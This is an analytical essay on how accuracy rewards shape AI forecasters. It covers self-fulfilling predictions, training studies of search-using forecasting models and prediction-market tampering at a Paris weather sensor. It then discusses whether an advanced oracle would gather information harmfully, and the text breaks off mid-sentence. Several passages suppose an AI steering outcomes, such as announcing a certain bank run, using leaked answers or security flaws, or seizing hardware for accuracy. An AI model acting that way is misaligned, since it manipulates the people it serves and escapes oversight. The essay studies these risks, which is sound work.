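A forecaster rewarded for accuracy, even one with only a little influence, gains by looking after pumps that will probably run and neglecting pumps that will probably fail. Bettors who can tamper with the event they bet on face a similar temptation.

Choosing another strictly proper rule won't remove this incentive. Under any such rule, the expected score is a strictly convex function of the belief, so at any belief between 0 and 1, a small shift in at least one direction raises the score.

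### When the forecast changes the outcome

Even a forecaster who can only report may have some control over the outcome if people act on the report. A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues write f(*p*) for the event's probability once the forecaster has announced *p*. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score when the forecaster takes this effect into account. It is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if f(*p*) = *p*, so that the announced probability is correct after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty.

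The honest forecast and the one with the highest expected reward can differ even when forecasts only mildly affect the outcome. Suppose the maintenance crew neglects pumps that it expects to fail. With a forecast of 0.3, the chance of failure is 0.3, and each change of 0.1 in the forecast moves that chance by 0.02 in the same direction. The only honest forecast is 0.3, which has an expected Brier reward of 0.790. But a forecast of 0.233 lowers the chance of failure to 0.287 and raises the expected reward to 0.793, because the pump becomes more predictable by enough to outweigh the small loss of accuracy.

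With twice as much influence, the best report is 0, although the pump then still has an 18% chance of failing. More generally, if the chance moves by α for each unit change in the report, the best report under the Brier score satisfies

*p* − f(*p*) = α(*p* − ½),

unless the best report is 0 or 1. The forecaster exaggerates towards whichever end is closer.

In this example the exaggeration happens to help the pump. Oesterheld and colleagues give a less comfortable one, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and depositors read the forecast. The chance of a run after a forecast of *p* is

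f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier reward, 0.1 and 0.9 both earn 0.91, so the AI has no reason to prefer 0.1, under which the bank probably survives. If it can report any probability, it does best by announcing that a run is certain. This raises the chance of a run to 0.946, which is also the expected reward. The best reassuring forecast, roughly 0.03, earns about 0.922.

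Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019) raises the same worry informally. Its characters discuss whether a machine built only to predict accurately would start making self-fulfilling prophecies, meaning predictions that become more likely to come true because somebody made them (LessWrong, *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*). One reader objected that a machine trained in the usual way wouldn't do this by default. The mathematics can't settle that objection because it shows only which report scores best, not whether a particular machine will find it.

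How much a better scoring rule can help depends on the number of possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only honest report is not the best one, even when the forecast has a fairly weak influence. Under mild conditions, honest reports short of certainty are almost never optimal. For a yes-or-no question, a designer who knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can choose a rule that keeps the best report as close to honest as desired. But any such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. For example, it might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half.

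With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible influence of a given strength. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, using the Brier score. The average straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the resulting ones was 0.10.

Another approach is to stop the forecaster from taking its influence into account. Under suitable conditions, a forecaster that repeatedly adjusts its report to match the current chance, treating that chance as given, will reach a fixed point. Which fixed point it reaches depends on where it started, not on which is easiest to predict. Other designs, such as counterfactual oracles, reward only forecasts that nobody reads.

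A forecaster can also use a forecast to gather information, even if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Suppose the pump forecaster reports on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a separate Brier reward for each report. If Monday's report is 0.6 or higher, the mechanic carries out a conclusive inspection and records the result, but repairs nothing. Reporting 0.6 instead of the honest 0.3 lowers Monday's expected reward by 0.09, but the inspection raises Tuesday's by 0.21, for an overall gain of 0.12. The Brier score is strictly proper for each report on its own, but honest reporting may not maximize the total reward when one report affects what the forecaster will know before the next.

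### Two questions that separate the motives

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to tell an agent's goals from the side effects of its actions. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he still would if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money, but not to destroy the car.

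By the same reasoning, a forecaster who runs the stress test that breaks 10% of sound pumps intends to learn about the pump, not to break it. Leaving the pump alone would be just as good as testing it if the forecaster were guaranteed the knowledge without the test, but not if only the extra breakages were guaranteed.

For a prediction reward, this suggests asking whether the agent would still take an action if it couldn't see the result, and whether it would do so if the action left the outcome unchanged. The table gives the expected Brier reward in each case, ignoring anything the agent gives up by acting. An action is worth taking only if its expected reward is above 0.79.

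| Action | Result hidden | Outcome unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusive inspection | 0.79 | 1 |
| Replacing the seal | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Stress test that breaks 10% of sound pumps | 0.77 | 1 |
| Stress test that breaks 80% of sound pumps | 0.88 | 1 |
| Random control box | 0.75 | 0.79 |

For the stress tests, "outcome unchanged" means that the forecaster still learns which pumps are weak but nothing breaks. The inspection and the gentler stress test are worthwhile only for the information they provide, while replacing the seal is worthwhile only because it gives control over the outcome. The harsher stress test would be worthwhile for either reason alone.

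The last row requires considering both questions together. The control box is equally likely to shut the pump down for the month or to keep it running, and a lamp shows which. With the lamp hidden, the box only makes the pump harder to predict. If the box had no effect on the pump, the lamp wouldn't help predict it. The lamp and the box's effect together let the forecaster report with certainty, so using the box is worth 0.21 even though the answer to both questions is no. Ward and colleagues refine their definition to cover cases like this, where an agent acts for several reasons and no single one would be enough. Their example is a woman who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits.

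The questions reveal an agent's motives only if it notices the change and adapts to it. An AI system that always saw test results during training might keep running tests out of habit after somebody hides the results. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour matches intention, as they define it, if the agent still acts optimally after such changes and adapts only when it gains from adapting.

For the self-driving car, the questions suggest that it edges into the other driver's lane to get information. If it couldn't see how the driver reacted, it would risk a collision and learn nothing. Under the model's assumptions, edging over also doesn't change whether the driver is attentive, which is what the car is trying to find out. But the car does intend to make the driver react. It could stay in its own lane if the driver were certain to react in the same revealing way anyway.

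## What AI forecasting agents and prediction market traders do

In 2026, several research groups trained language models to search for evidence and then make a forecast, and rewarded them according to the forecast's accuracy. Traders on prediction markets also look for information, and their reward is similar because they make money when events turn out as they bet. French police are investigating whether somebody tampered with a thermometer used to settle bets on the weather in Paris.

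### Forecasting the past

An agent can't learn from a forecast until the outcome is known. FutureWorld, the live training system described earlier, waits about a day for each answer. A faster method is to ask a model about events that have already happened, but only after its training ended, and show it only material published by a chosen date. In *FORECAST-DOJO*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such an environment from 18.8 million dated news articles and 1,568 events on Polymarket, a prediction market. A Polymarket contract pays $1 if an event happens, so its price is roughly the probability that traders give the event.

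On each of several dates before the event, the agent can search the articles available by then, read some of them in full and run calculations. It then reports a probability for every possible outcome.

The researchers tested 12 models on 230 events, with and without these tools. They added up the squared errors for all outcomes, so the Brier score could range from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. All 12 models did better with the tools. GPT-5.5, for example, improved from 0.698 to 0.564. With tools, the models' average score also improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, as more news came out. Without tools, it stayed near 0.769. No model matched the market's prices, which scored 0.498, although traders may have known things that weren't in the archive.

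This confirms that information is valuable to a forecasting model, but it doesn't show that a prediction reward teaches a model to look for information, because the researchers told these models to do research and didn't train them on the results.

### The information gap and the reporting gap

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did train a model on the results, using the same environment and starting from the open model GLM-4.5-Air. They created 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 Polymarket events, using three to ten forecast dates per event. The reward was minus the Brier score, with small penalties for badly formatted answers and calls to tools that didn't exist. The model could make up to 200 tool calls per forecast, and valid calls didn't lower the reward.

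The model attempted each task 16 times. Training then made the attempts that scored above the average of the 16 more likely, and the others less likely. The update applied to everything the model wrote during an attempt, including its search queries, so it could reinforce useful searches, as in FutureWorld.

A forecaster like this can fall short in two ways. It can miss evidence, or it can draw the wrong probability from the evidence it has. Write *a* for the best forecast that anyone could make from the whole archive, *f* for the best forecast from what the agent found, and *r* for what it reported. Ye and colleagues prove that

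expected shortfall = average of D(*a*, *f*) + average of D(*f*, *r*).

D is the Bregman divergence, the expected score a forecaster loses by reporting the second probability when the first is correct. The first term is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap.

Suppose the factory's files contain the result of the strong pump test. A forecaster who doesn't open them should report 0.30, but reports 0.40. On average, not having the test result lowers the reward by 0.089 and misreporting lowers it by another 0.01, for a total of 0.099. The forecaster could recover the first loss by opening the files and the second by reasoning more carefully. Either change would raise the average score, so a higher score alone isn't enough to tell which one the forecaster made.

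Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on the 230 test events and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. On FutureX, a separate set of forecasting questions, its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

### Swapping the readers

To find out how much of the improvement came from better searching, Ye and colleagues collected the articles that the original model had found and those that the trained model, AlphaBet, had found. They removed the queries, reasoning and forecasts, and gave each set of articles to four models that couldn't search for themselves. These are the Brier scores:

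| Model reading the articles | No articles | Original model's articles | AlphaBet's articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (original) | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every reader did better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no part in the training, so AlphaBet had learned to find articles that help other models, not just ones that suit its own way of reading. This is good evidence that a reward for accuracy alone can improve how a model searches.

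Reporting improved much more. With the same articles, AlphaBet beat the original model by 0.058 to 0.060. Better evidence therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the difference between the two models when each reads its own articles. The original model was already fairly good at research, since its articles improved every reader's score by 0.10 to 0.12 compared with having none.

The swap doesn't account for the whole improvement in the main test. The original model scored 0.702 when it only had to read its articles and 0.731 when it did both the research and the forecast. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because the main test gave an unusable answer the worst possible score, while the swap counted it as an even spread of probabilities.

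Ye and colleagues also trained a version that could carry notes from one forecast date to the next. It scored 0.630, slightly worse than the version without notes. They suggest this is because training rewarded each date separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved a later forecast. The pump forecaster had a reason to shade Monday's report to get an inspection before Tuesday's only because the rewards for both reports counted.

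A strictly proper reward can also stop being proper during training. The usual version of the training method takes each attempt's score minus its group's average and divides it by the spread of the group's scores, which can depend on which outcome happened. Suppose the pump forecaster's scores vary twice as much when the pump fails as when it runs. Dividing by the spread then gives failures half the weight, which pushes a forecaster who believes the chance of failure is 0.30 towards reporting about 0.18. Ye and colleagues left the division out. When the reward was the log score, restoring the division raised the Brier score from 0.687 to 0.779, although the model picked the right outcome about as often.

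### Why better-informed agents may search less

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The reward was one minus the Brier score. In each run the model had ten turns and could make at most three web searches, though it could also open web pages, consult Wikipedia and download financial data. It couldn't see the market's price.

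After training, the model attempted 2.25 searches per run, down from 3.8. Its calibration error, which measures how far its stated probabilities are from how often the events happen, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It also submitted a forecast on nearly every question, up from 79%.

Some of the searches the trained model gave up were useless, since the original model averaged 3.8 attempts with a limit of three and so often tried to search after reaching the limit. Afifi and colleagues say that the trained model also repeats itself less after a search returns nothing, and reasons more from what it has already found. The limit on turns probably mattered too, because a run that ended without a forecast earned 0.55, while forecasting 0.5 without any research would have earned 0.75. Training could therefore raise the reward by teaching the model to forecast before running out of turns.

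Even without such limits, a forecaster who wants to be well informed doesn't necessarily ask more questions. The strong pump test is worth about as much as 18 weak ones, so a forecaster who learns where to find it can run one test instead of a dozen and still know more. In the Forecast-Dojo experiments, Ye and colleagues compared how much the 12 models' forecasts improved over the life of an event with how the models did their research. Improvement correlated at 0.31 with the number of searches, 0.49 with the number of articles read and 0.74 with the amount of new evidence the model wrote down. These figures are rough because there were only 12 models, but they fit the idea that what a model finds matters more than how many searches it runs.

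Training can also make a model search more or less, depending on the starting point. In another Forecast-Dojo experiment, a small model that rarely used its tools learned to use them more by copying a larger model's research. Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air for comparison with AlphaBet, using the method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), in which a model forecasts from passages that the researchers have already chosen. When they then gave the trained model search tools, it used them less than the original GLM-4.5-Air did.

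| What the model practised | Tool use per forecast | Forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a larger model's research | 1.4 calls, then 3.7 | Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749 |
| Forecasting from chosen passages | 12.4 calls, then 8.3 | Brier score rose from 0.731 to 0.765 |
| Searching for a Brier reward | 3.8 search attempts, then 2.25 | Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 |

The middle row is consistent with a model neglecting research when its reward never depended on doing any. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model in that row gives a probability for only one answer and the researchers had to fill in the rest. On FutureX, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583.

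The last row is weaker evidence about searching than it looks, because calibration error also fell, from 0.170 to 0.103, when Afifi and colleagues trained and tested the model without search. A model can therefore become better calibrated without gathering more information. On the 265 test questions, the trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Both were slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 0.5 every time would have scored. The questions were hard, chosen because traders were still undecided, but the scores give little evidence that either model learned much about the outcomes from its research.

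The best piece of evidence was the market's price. When Afifi and colleagues let the models see it, the models' scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. In one run, though, the trained model never looked at the price even though it was available. It had been trained in an environment without prices and apparently hadn't learned that they were useful. Han and colleagues didn't block prediction market sites in FutureWorld, and they acknowledge that these sites could give an agent a substantial advantage. An agent there might learn to look up other people's forecasts because that is the quickest way to produce a good one.

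### Keeping the answer out of reach

The most valuable document for a forecaster is one that reports the outcome. Reading next month's maintenance log would be worth 0.21 to the pump forecaster, as much as a conclusive inspection. A forecaster earns the same reward for looking up the answer as for predicting it, so researchers who train models on past events have to keep the answer hidden.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of leakage. In feature leakage, information from after the forecast date gets into the material the model sees. In parametric leakage, the model already encountered the outcome during training. Using events from after the model's release prevents parametric leakage. Feature leakage is harder to prevent, and the split between the information gap and the reporting gap depends on preventing it. An agent that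 found a leaked result could do better than the best possible forecast from the archive, and its score would no longer measure forecasting.

Chandak and colleagues explain that a search engine limited to results from before a certain date can still reveal later information, because websites update old articles and later events can affect which articles rank highest. They instead used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and gave the model no news from the month before each question was resolved. They also found that the questions, which a language model had written from news articles, sometimes gave away the answer. A model trained on the uncorrected questions became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

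Afifi and colleagues let their model search the web, so they put every result through a filter with three layers:

- A blocklist excludes prediction market sites and known copies of them.
- A date filter drops pages from after the cutoff and deletes lines that mention later facts.
- Another language model, Claude Haiku, reads each remaining result and decides whether it gives away the outcome.

They publish two complete runs on the question of whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a cutoff of 11 June. Before its first search, the trained model wrote that it should avoid search terms that might reveal the outcome. The filter then rejected two pages the model tried to open. By the third search, the model's estimate had fallen to 0.08. That search found an April article about negotiations between the two countries, and the estimate rose to 0.75.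 After reading further, the model concluded that intermediaries were handling the talks and submitted 0.20. Claude Opus 4.5, which also had a page rejected, submitted 0.35. No meeting took place.

Neither model tried to get around the filter. Two runs are too few to show how often an agent would try, and a model has little opportunity to learn to do so if the filter works. The damage in Chandak and colleagues' experiment did not require a deliberate search for the answer, because the questions already contained hints.

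FutureWorld avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but the answers can arrive late. Over five days, Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of the questions because they couldn't find the outcomes in time. Nobody can look up the answer to a live question, but someone who can act in the world may be able to influence the outcome. FutureWorld's agents could only search, while people who bet on live questions can also act.

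### Hirshleifer on the value of knowing early

*The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, a 1971 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, explains why people may spend too much on learning what will happen. It distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will learn in time, such as next week's weather, while discovery is finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a use for a new material.

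Suppose people can bet on the factory pump. A contract that pays $1 if the pump fails costs 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if it runs costs 70 cents. A trader can buy 1,000 of either, and can first do a secret inspection that shows for certain whether the pump will fail. The trader then makes $700 on the first contract if the pump will fail, or $300 on the second if it will run. The expected profit is 0.3 × $700 + 0.7 × $300 = $420, so the inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

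The other traders lose the same $420. If the inspection cost $400, the trader would gain $20, but everyone together would be $400 worse off, because the inspection wouldn't change whether the pump fails. An inspection might also help the factory, for example by giving it time to order a spare part, but the trader's $420 doesn't depend on how much that help is worth. Hirshleifer concluded that the private value of foreknowledge can exceed its social value, even when it has some social value. He pointed out that inventors can have the same opportunity, since they can bet on the price changes their inventions will cause.

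A scoring rule has a similar flaw, though the money comes from the buyer of the forecast. The factory's Brier reward for certainty about the pump is 0.21 whether the factory can act on the forecast or will find out for itself an hour later. To fix this, McCarthy proposed selling the client's business to the weatherman.

### Private polls and an early look at a public one

Before the 2024 US presidential election, a French trader known as Théo bet tens of millions of dollars on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had paid for private polls on how people expected their neighbours to vote. He thought some Trump supporters wouldn't admit their preference to a pollster but might attribute it to a neighbour. Polymarket looked into his bets before the election and said it had found no evidence of manipulation.

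If his account is accurate, this is the clearest human example of a prediction reward leading someone to pay for new evidence. A poll is expensive for an ordinary gambler but cheap for someone with tens of millions of dollars at stake. The polls were secret, so others could learn from them only through the market price, and many observers at the time didn't know whether that price reflected evidence or one rich man's opinion.

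Other traders have gathered evidence more easily, without changing the outcomes they were betting on. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentions stories of people standing outside the Super Bowl stadium to time the national anthem, and reading a musician's website code for signs of an unannounced album.

In November 2026, a trader drew attention for bets placed about an hour before *The New York Times* and Siena published an election poll. *Polymarket Probes Suspicious Election Poll Bets* (Basis Desk, 2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage, reported that the trader made more than $77,000 and that Polymarket opened an investigation. The trader was suspected of having seen the poll early. A day later, Abrams (2026) reported in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* that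 the trader's wider betting history suggested other explanations. The suspicion was unproven as of those reports.

If the trader did see the poll, the case fits Hirshleifer's argument almost perfectly. Everyone was going to learn the result within the hour, so knowing it early would have let the trader take money from other traders without giving the public any new information. It would also be a case of seeking information, since the poll result would have been the same whatever the trader did.

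Such suspicions are common. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that by late October, Polymarket had referred at least two of its investigations to the federal regulator. Its main competitor, Kalshi, banned and fined several political candidates in April for betting on themselves. A candidate may know more about the campaign than other traders and can also affect the result by campaigning badly or dropping out, so such a bet can reward both information and control.

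### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket also lets people bet on the highest temperature in Paris each day. Until April 2026, it settled these bets with readings from an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evening of 6 April, the reading suddenly rose to 22°C after averaging 18°C that afternoon. A user who had bet on 22°C won $14,000, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

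Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes another jump on 15 April. The day had been cooling when the temperature reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes and the humidity dropped abruptly. One trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet. NPR cites an analysis that found no similar spike at any other station in the area, and reports that the trader later deleted the account.

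Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. As of 23 April, the investigation was under way and nobody had confirmed the cause, although people on weather forums suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Polymarket had already switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget.

If somebody did heat the sensor, they were controlling the measurement that stood in for the outcome. They learned nothing about the weather and didn't need to, because they were paid based only on the reading, regardless of the effect on pilots and air traffic controllers who rely on the same station. Insurance Journal mentions another attempt to influence this kind of measurement. An Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes.

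The thermometer case also shows how a market rewards control differently from a scoring rule. A forecaster with a Brier reward usually gains by pushing an event in the direction it was already likely to go, whereas a trader gains most by causing something that nobody else expects. The winning trader on 15 April paid about half a cent for each dollar of payout, which implies that the result was considered very unlikely. At those odds, betting $119 on the expected result would have made a profit of less than a dollar.

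An AI system could face the trader's version of the incentive if its reward depended on beating the market. Ye, Zhang and colleagues calculate such a measure, the model's log score minus the market's, but use it only to evaluate forecasts. If it were the reward, an agent would earn about 5.3 points by forcing an event with a market probability of 0.5%, and about 0.005 by preventing it. Under the ordinary log score, an agent that could force either result would have no reason to prefer the surprising one.

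The AI agents in these studies could search, read and calculate, but they couldn't heat a thermometer or pressure a journalist, so their good behaviour doesn't show what an agent with more freedom would do. They also learned differently from a human trader, who can read on Polymarket's website which sensor settles a bet and plan from that. AlphaBet's training strengthens only what the model does in its attempts, so it can't teach a kind of tampering that never occurs in them. A model that could plan from a written description, as a trader does, wouldn't need to discover tampering by trial and error.

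The traders' cases don't show how common such behaviour would be, because reporters and investigators look for suspicious wins. People bet about $1.4 million on the Paris temperature for those two days, and most of them presumably didn't tamper with the sensor.

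## Whether an advanced predictor would gather information harmfully

A forecasting agent that can only search and read has few ways to hurt anyone while looking for an answer. AI safety researchers worry more about much more capable systems, often oracles, which are AIs built only to answer questions or make predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even a system whose only goal is to answer questions would have subgoals, including improving its own code and "acquiring necessary information". *Oracle AI*, a page on the LessWrong forum's wiki, extends his reasoning and suggests that an oracle might give a better answer if it turned all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill every living thing.

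The argument behind this worry has five premises:

1. Better information raises the system's expected score.
2. The system chooses its actions because they raise the score.
3. Its possible actions include ways of learning that harm other people.
4. Those harms cost the system nothing.
5. However much the system has learned, it can still gain by learning more.

If all five are true, the system has no reason to stop gathering information when it runs out of harmless sources. Most of the disagreement is about whether training would produce a system that chooses its actions because they raise its score.

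### What information and computing power would add

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the first premise is true of nearly all free information that could change the forecast. Computing power is different because a faster computer provides no new observations. A pump forecaster with unlimited computing power but no test result should still report 0.30.

More computation helps a forecaster draw the right probability from evidence it already has. It can also settle some questions by itself, such as whether a large number is prime. An oracle therefore has an incentive to acquire more hardware if its answers are less accurate than its evidence allows. This is often true of today's models, and most of AlphaBet's improvement came from using evidence better.

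Information can also be useful to a system that doesn't care about accuracy. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies convergent instrumental goals, which help an agent achieve a wide range of other goals. Tarsney represents each position an agent might be in by the set of lotteries available to the agent, where a lottery gives a probability for every possible final outcome. As in the proof of Good's theorem, free information never shrinks this set, because the agent can ignore the information.

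Free information can enlarge the set, though. Suppose a factory manager must decide whether to order a spare part for the pump. With the strong test, one option is to order the part only if the test flags the pump. That gives a 27% chance of having a needed spare, 3% of lacking a needed one, 14% of having an unneeded one, and 56% of neither needing nor having one. The manager couldn't get those probabilities without the test. A manager who cares only about whether the pump fails has no use for the new option, but many other managers would have a use for it.

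Tarsney then supposes that the agent's goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. The agent may even accept some loss or risk to reach that position.

This result supports the idea that information is useful for many purposes, but it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so it can't show that training would produce such an agent. Tarsney also acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. Harmful ways of gathering information usually involve trade-offs too, and the result doesn't show how much harm an agent would do to learn more.

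### Whether fitting fixed data rewards looking for more

Language models first learn by gradient descent on a large collection of text. The training program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. One objection to the argument about oracles is that this process rewards a model for fitting the data it has and never for collecting more.

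The pump forecaster who exaggerated Monday's report gave up 0.09 in expected reward to gain 0.21 from an inspection before Tuesday's report. Suppose a model instead learns from a file of records from past Mondays and Tuesdays. Each Tuesday entry contains the same information whatever the model predicts for Monday. Exaggerating still lowers Monday's expected reward by 0.09 but no longer raises Tuesday's, so gradient descent moves the Monday report back towards 0.3.

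John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered money for a convincing account of how the prediction machine in Abram Demski's story would go wrong. Maxwell thought the machine might represent itself as just another object in the world, without recognising that the object was itself. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden replied that gradient descent would favour self-fulfilling predictions if the machine's predictions could affect the data used to score them. But he agreed that a model probably wouldn't behave this way if it couldn't influence its training data and nobody updated it afterwards. The same reasoning applies to bringing in new evidence, although they were discussing influence over outcomes.

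Another commenter, Evan Hubinger, was less reassured. He argued that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself. Such a model might recognise its outputs as its own actions, which it would have to do before it could plan to use them. Maxwell answered that training data usually contains no information about the model.

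A more general reply to the objection is that training shapes all of a capable predictor's internal choices to improve accuracy, including which parts of the input to focus on, which calculations to do first and when to stop. Yudkowsky similarly writes that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". If the system later gets access to the internet, or finds a security flaw in its own computer, it might use that to improve its accuracy too. This would not show up in its training scores, because it had no such opportunity during training.

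However, many kinds of model would get the same training scores. A model that predicted well during training and then crashed as soon as people started using it would get them too, but that is no reason to expect such a model. Pursuing accuracy by any available means is more plausible than crashing, because it extends something training has already strengthened. But gradient descent works in small steps, and a model only beginning to plan this way would sometimes mistake training for real use. It would then give up some accuracy for a benefit that never came, and training would weaken this tendency.

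Neither side has proved its case. The reply makes it plausible that a predictor trained on fixed data could pursue accuracy by any means. But many other predictors would fit the data equally well, and the reply doesn't show which one gradient descent would find.

### Agents that choose what to learn

Developers might deliberately build systems that seek information, even if training on fixed data never produced one by accident. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they have good reason to. A tool AI only provides information, and people approve and carry out every action. An agent AI acts on its own and learns by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to higher rewards. Gwern expects tool AIs to be less intelligent, efficient and commercially valuable than agents, partly because an agent can learn how to learn, for instance by choosing which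 examples to study and adjusting its own training settings.

Some experiments with forecasters and sensors support this. Agents that learned where to touch an object identified digits more accurately than one that touched at random, and the models in the Forecast-Dojo tests made better forecasts when they could search. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them.

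But a system can choose what to learn without being free to do much else. A surveillance system that picks which of ten cameras to watch gets some of the benefit Gwern describes, and the worst it can do is pick an uninformative one. Much of a language model's ability also comes from predicting fixed text, before any training as an agent. The commercial advantage of agents is a reason to expect more systems that gather information, but it doesn't determine how much freedom those systems need.

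### What consequence-invariant training requires

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a predictor that has no goals of its own. The design, called Scientist AI, learns from a fixed dataset and aims to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities you get by starting with a broad set of initial beliefs and updating them correctly on the data. The dataset records most human writing as something a particular person said, not as fact. This should lead the predictor to treat people's goals as facts about those people, instead of imitating them.

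The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of a model's deployed predictions never influence how training updates the model. The training objective, the update method and the choice of which saved version to use must not favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause, whether the developers have observed those effects, predicted them or merely hope for them.

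The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers can include later observations in the dataset for a new training run. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the current run doesn't reward attempts to manipulate future data collection, because its data is already fixed.

They also give a mathematical version of the requirement, based on symmetry. In one example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the predictor announces the chance that the next step will be to the right. If the announced chance is between 1/4 and 3/4, the true chance matches it. A predictor could therefore steer the counter to position 5 while making only correct forecasts, by announcing a high chance when the counter was below 5 and a low chance when it was above. A predictor that treated left and right symmetrically couldn't do this, because it would have to steer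 the counter just as strongly towards −5 from the mirror-image positions.

Bengio and colleagues note that a predictor that satisfies the mirror symmetry could still steer the counter towards zero. It could also drive the counter away from zero by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter was to the right of zero and 1/4 whenever it was to the left. This would earn an expected Brier reward of 0.81 per step, compared with 0.75 for announcing 1/2. A preference for predictable outcomes can therefore satisfy the symmetry, but the rule against using the effects of deployed predictions prevents training from rewarding that preference.

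### How the safety bound works

Training normally ends before a predictor matches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. Their guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. They call a predictor dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise those odds beyond a chosen limit, compared with never answering. A dangerous predictor would usually have to underestimate the harm many times in a coordinated way.

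They sort all possible predictors into groups with similar training error. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The proof is that, after training, the dangerous share of each group is at most *C* × *R*, so the dangerous share of all the groups together can't be larger. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the bound is 1, so the probability could be anything.

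To explain why *R* should be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a group would make each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, one flaw, such as a general failure to recognise slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, *R* would be at least 1%. They acknowledge that their estimate could fail if harmful errors tend to occur together in ways that barely affect the training error.

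They expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that favors dangerous predictors. Training could increase the dangerous share only if danger happened to be connected with something that training does reward. This expectation is reasonable, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C* rather than proving one. Neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a group would disprove a claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

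The wider safety argument also depends on several other assumptions:

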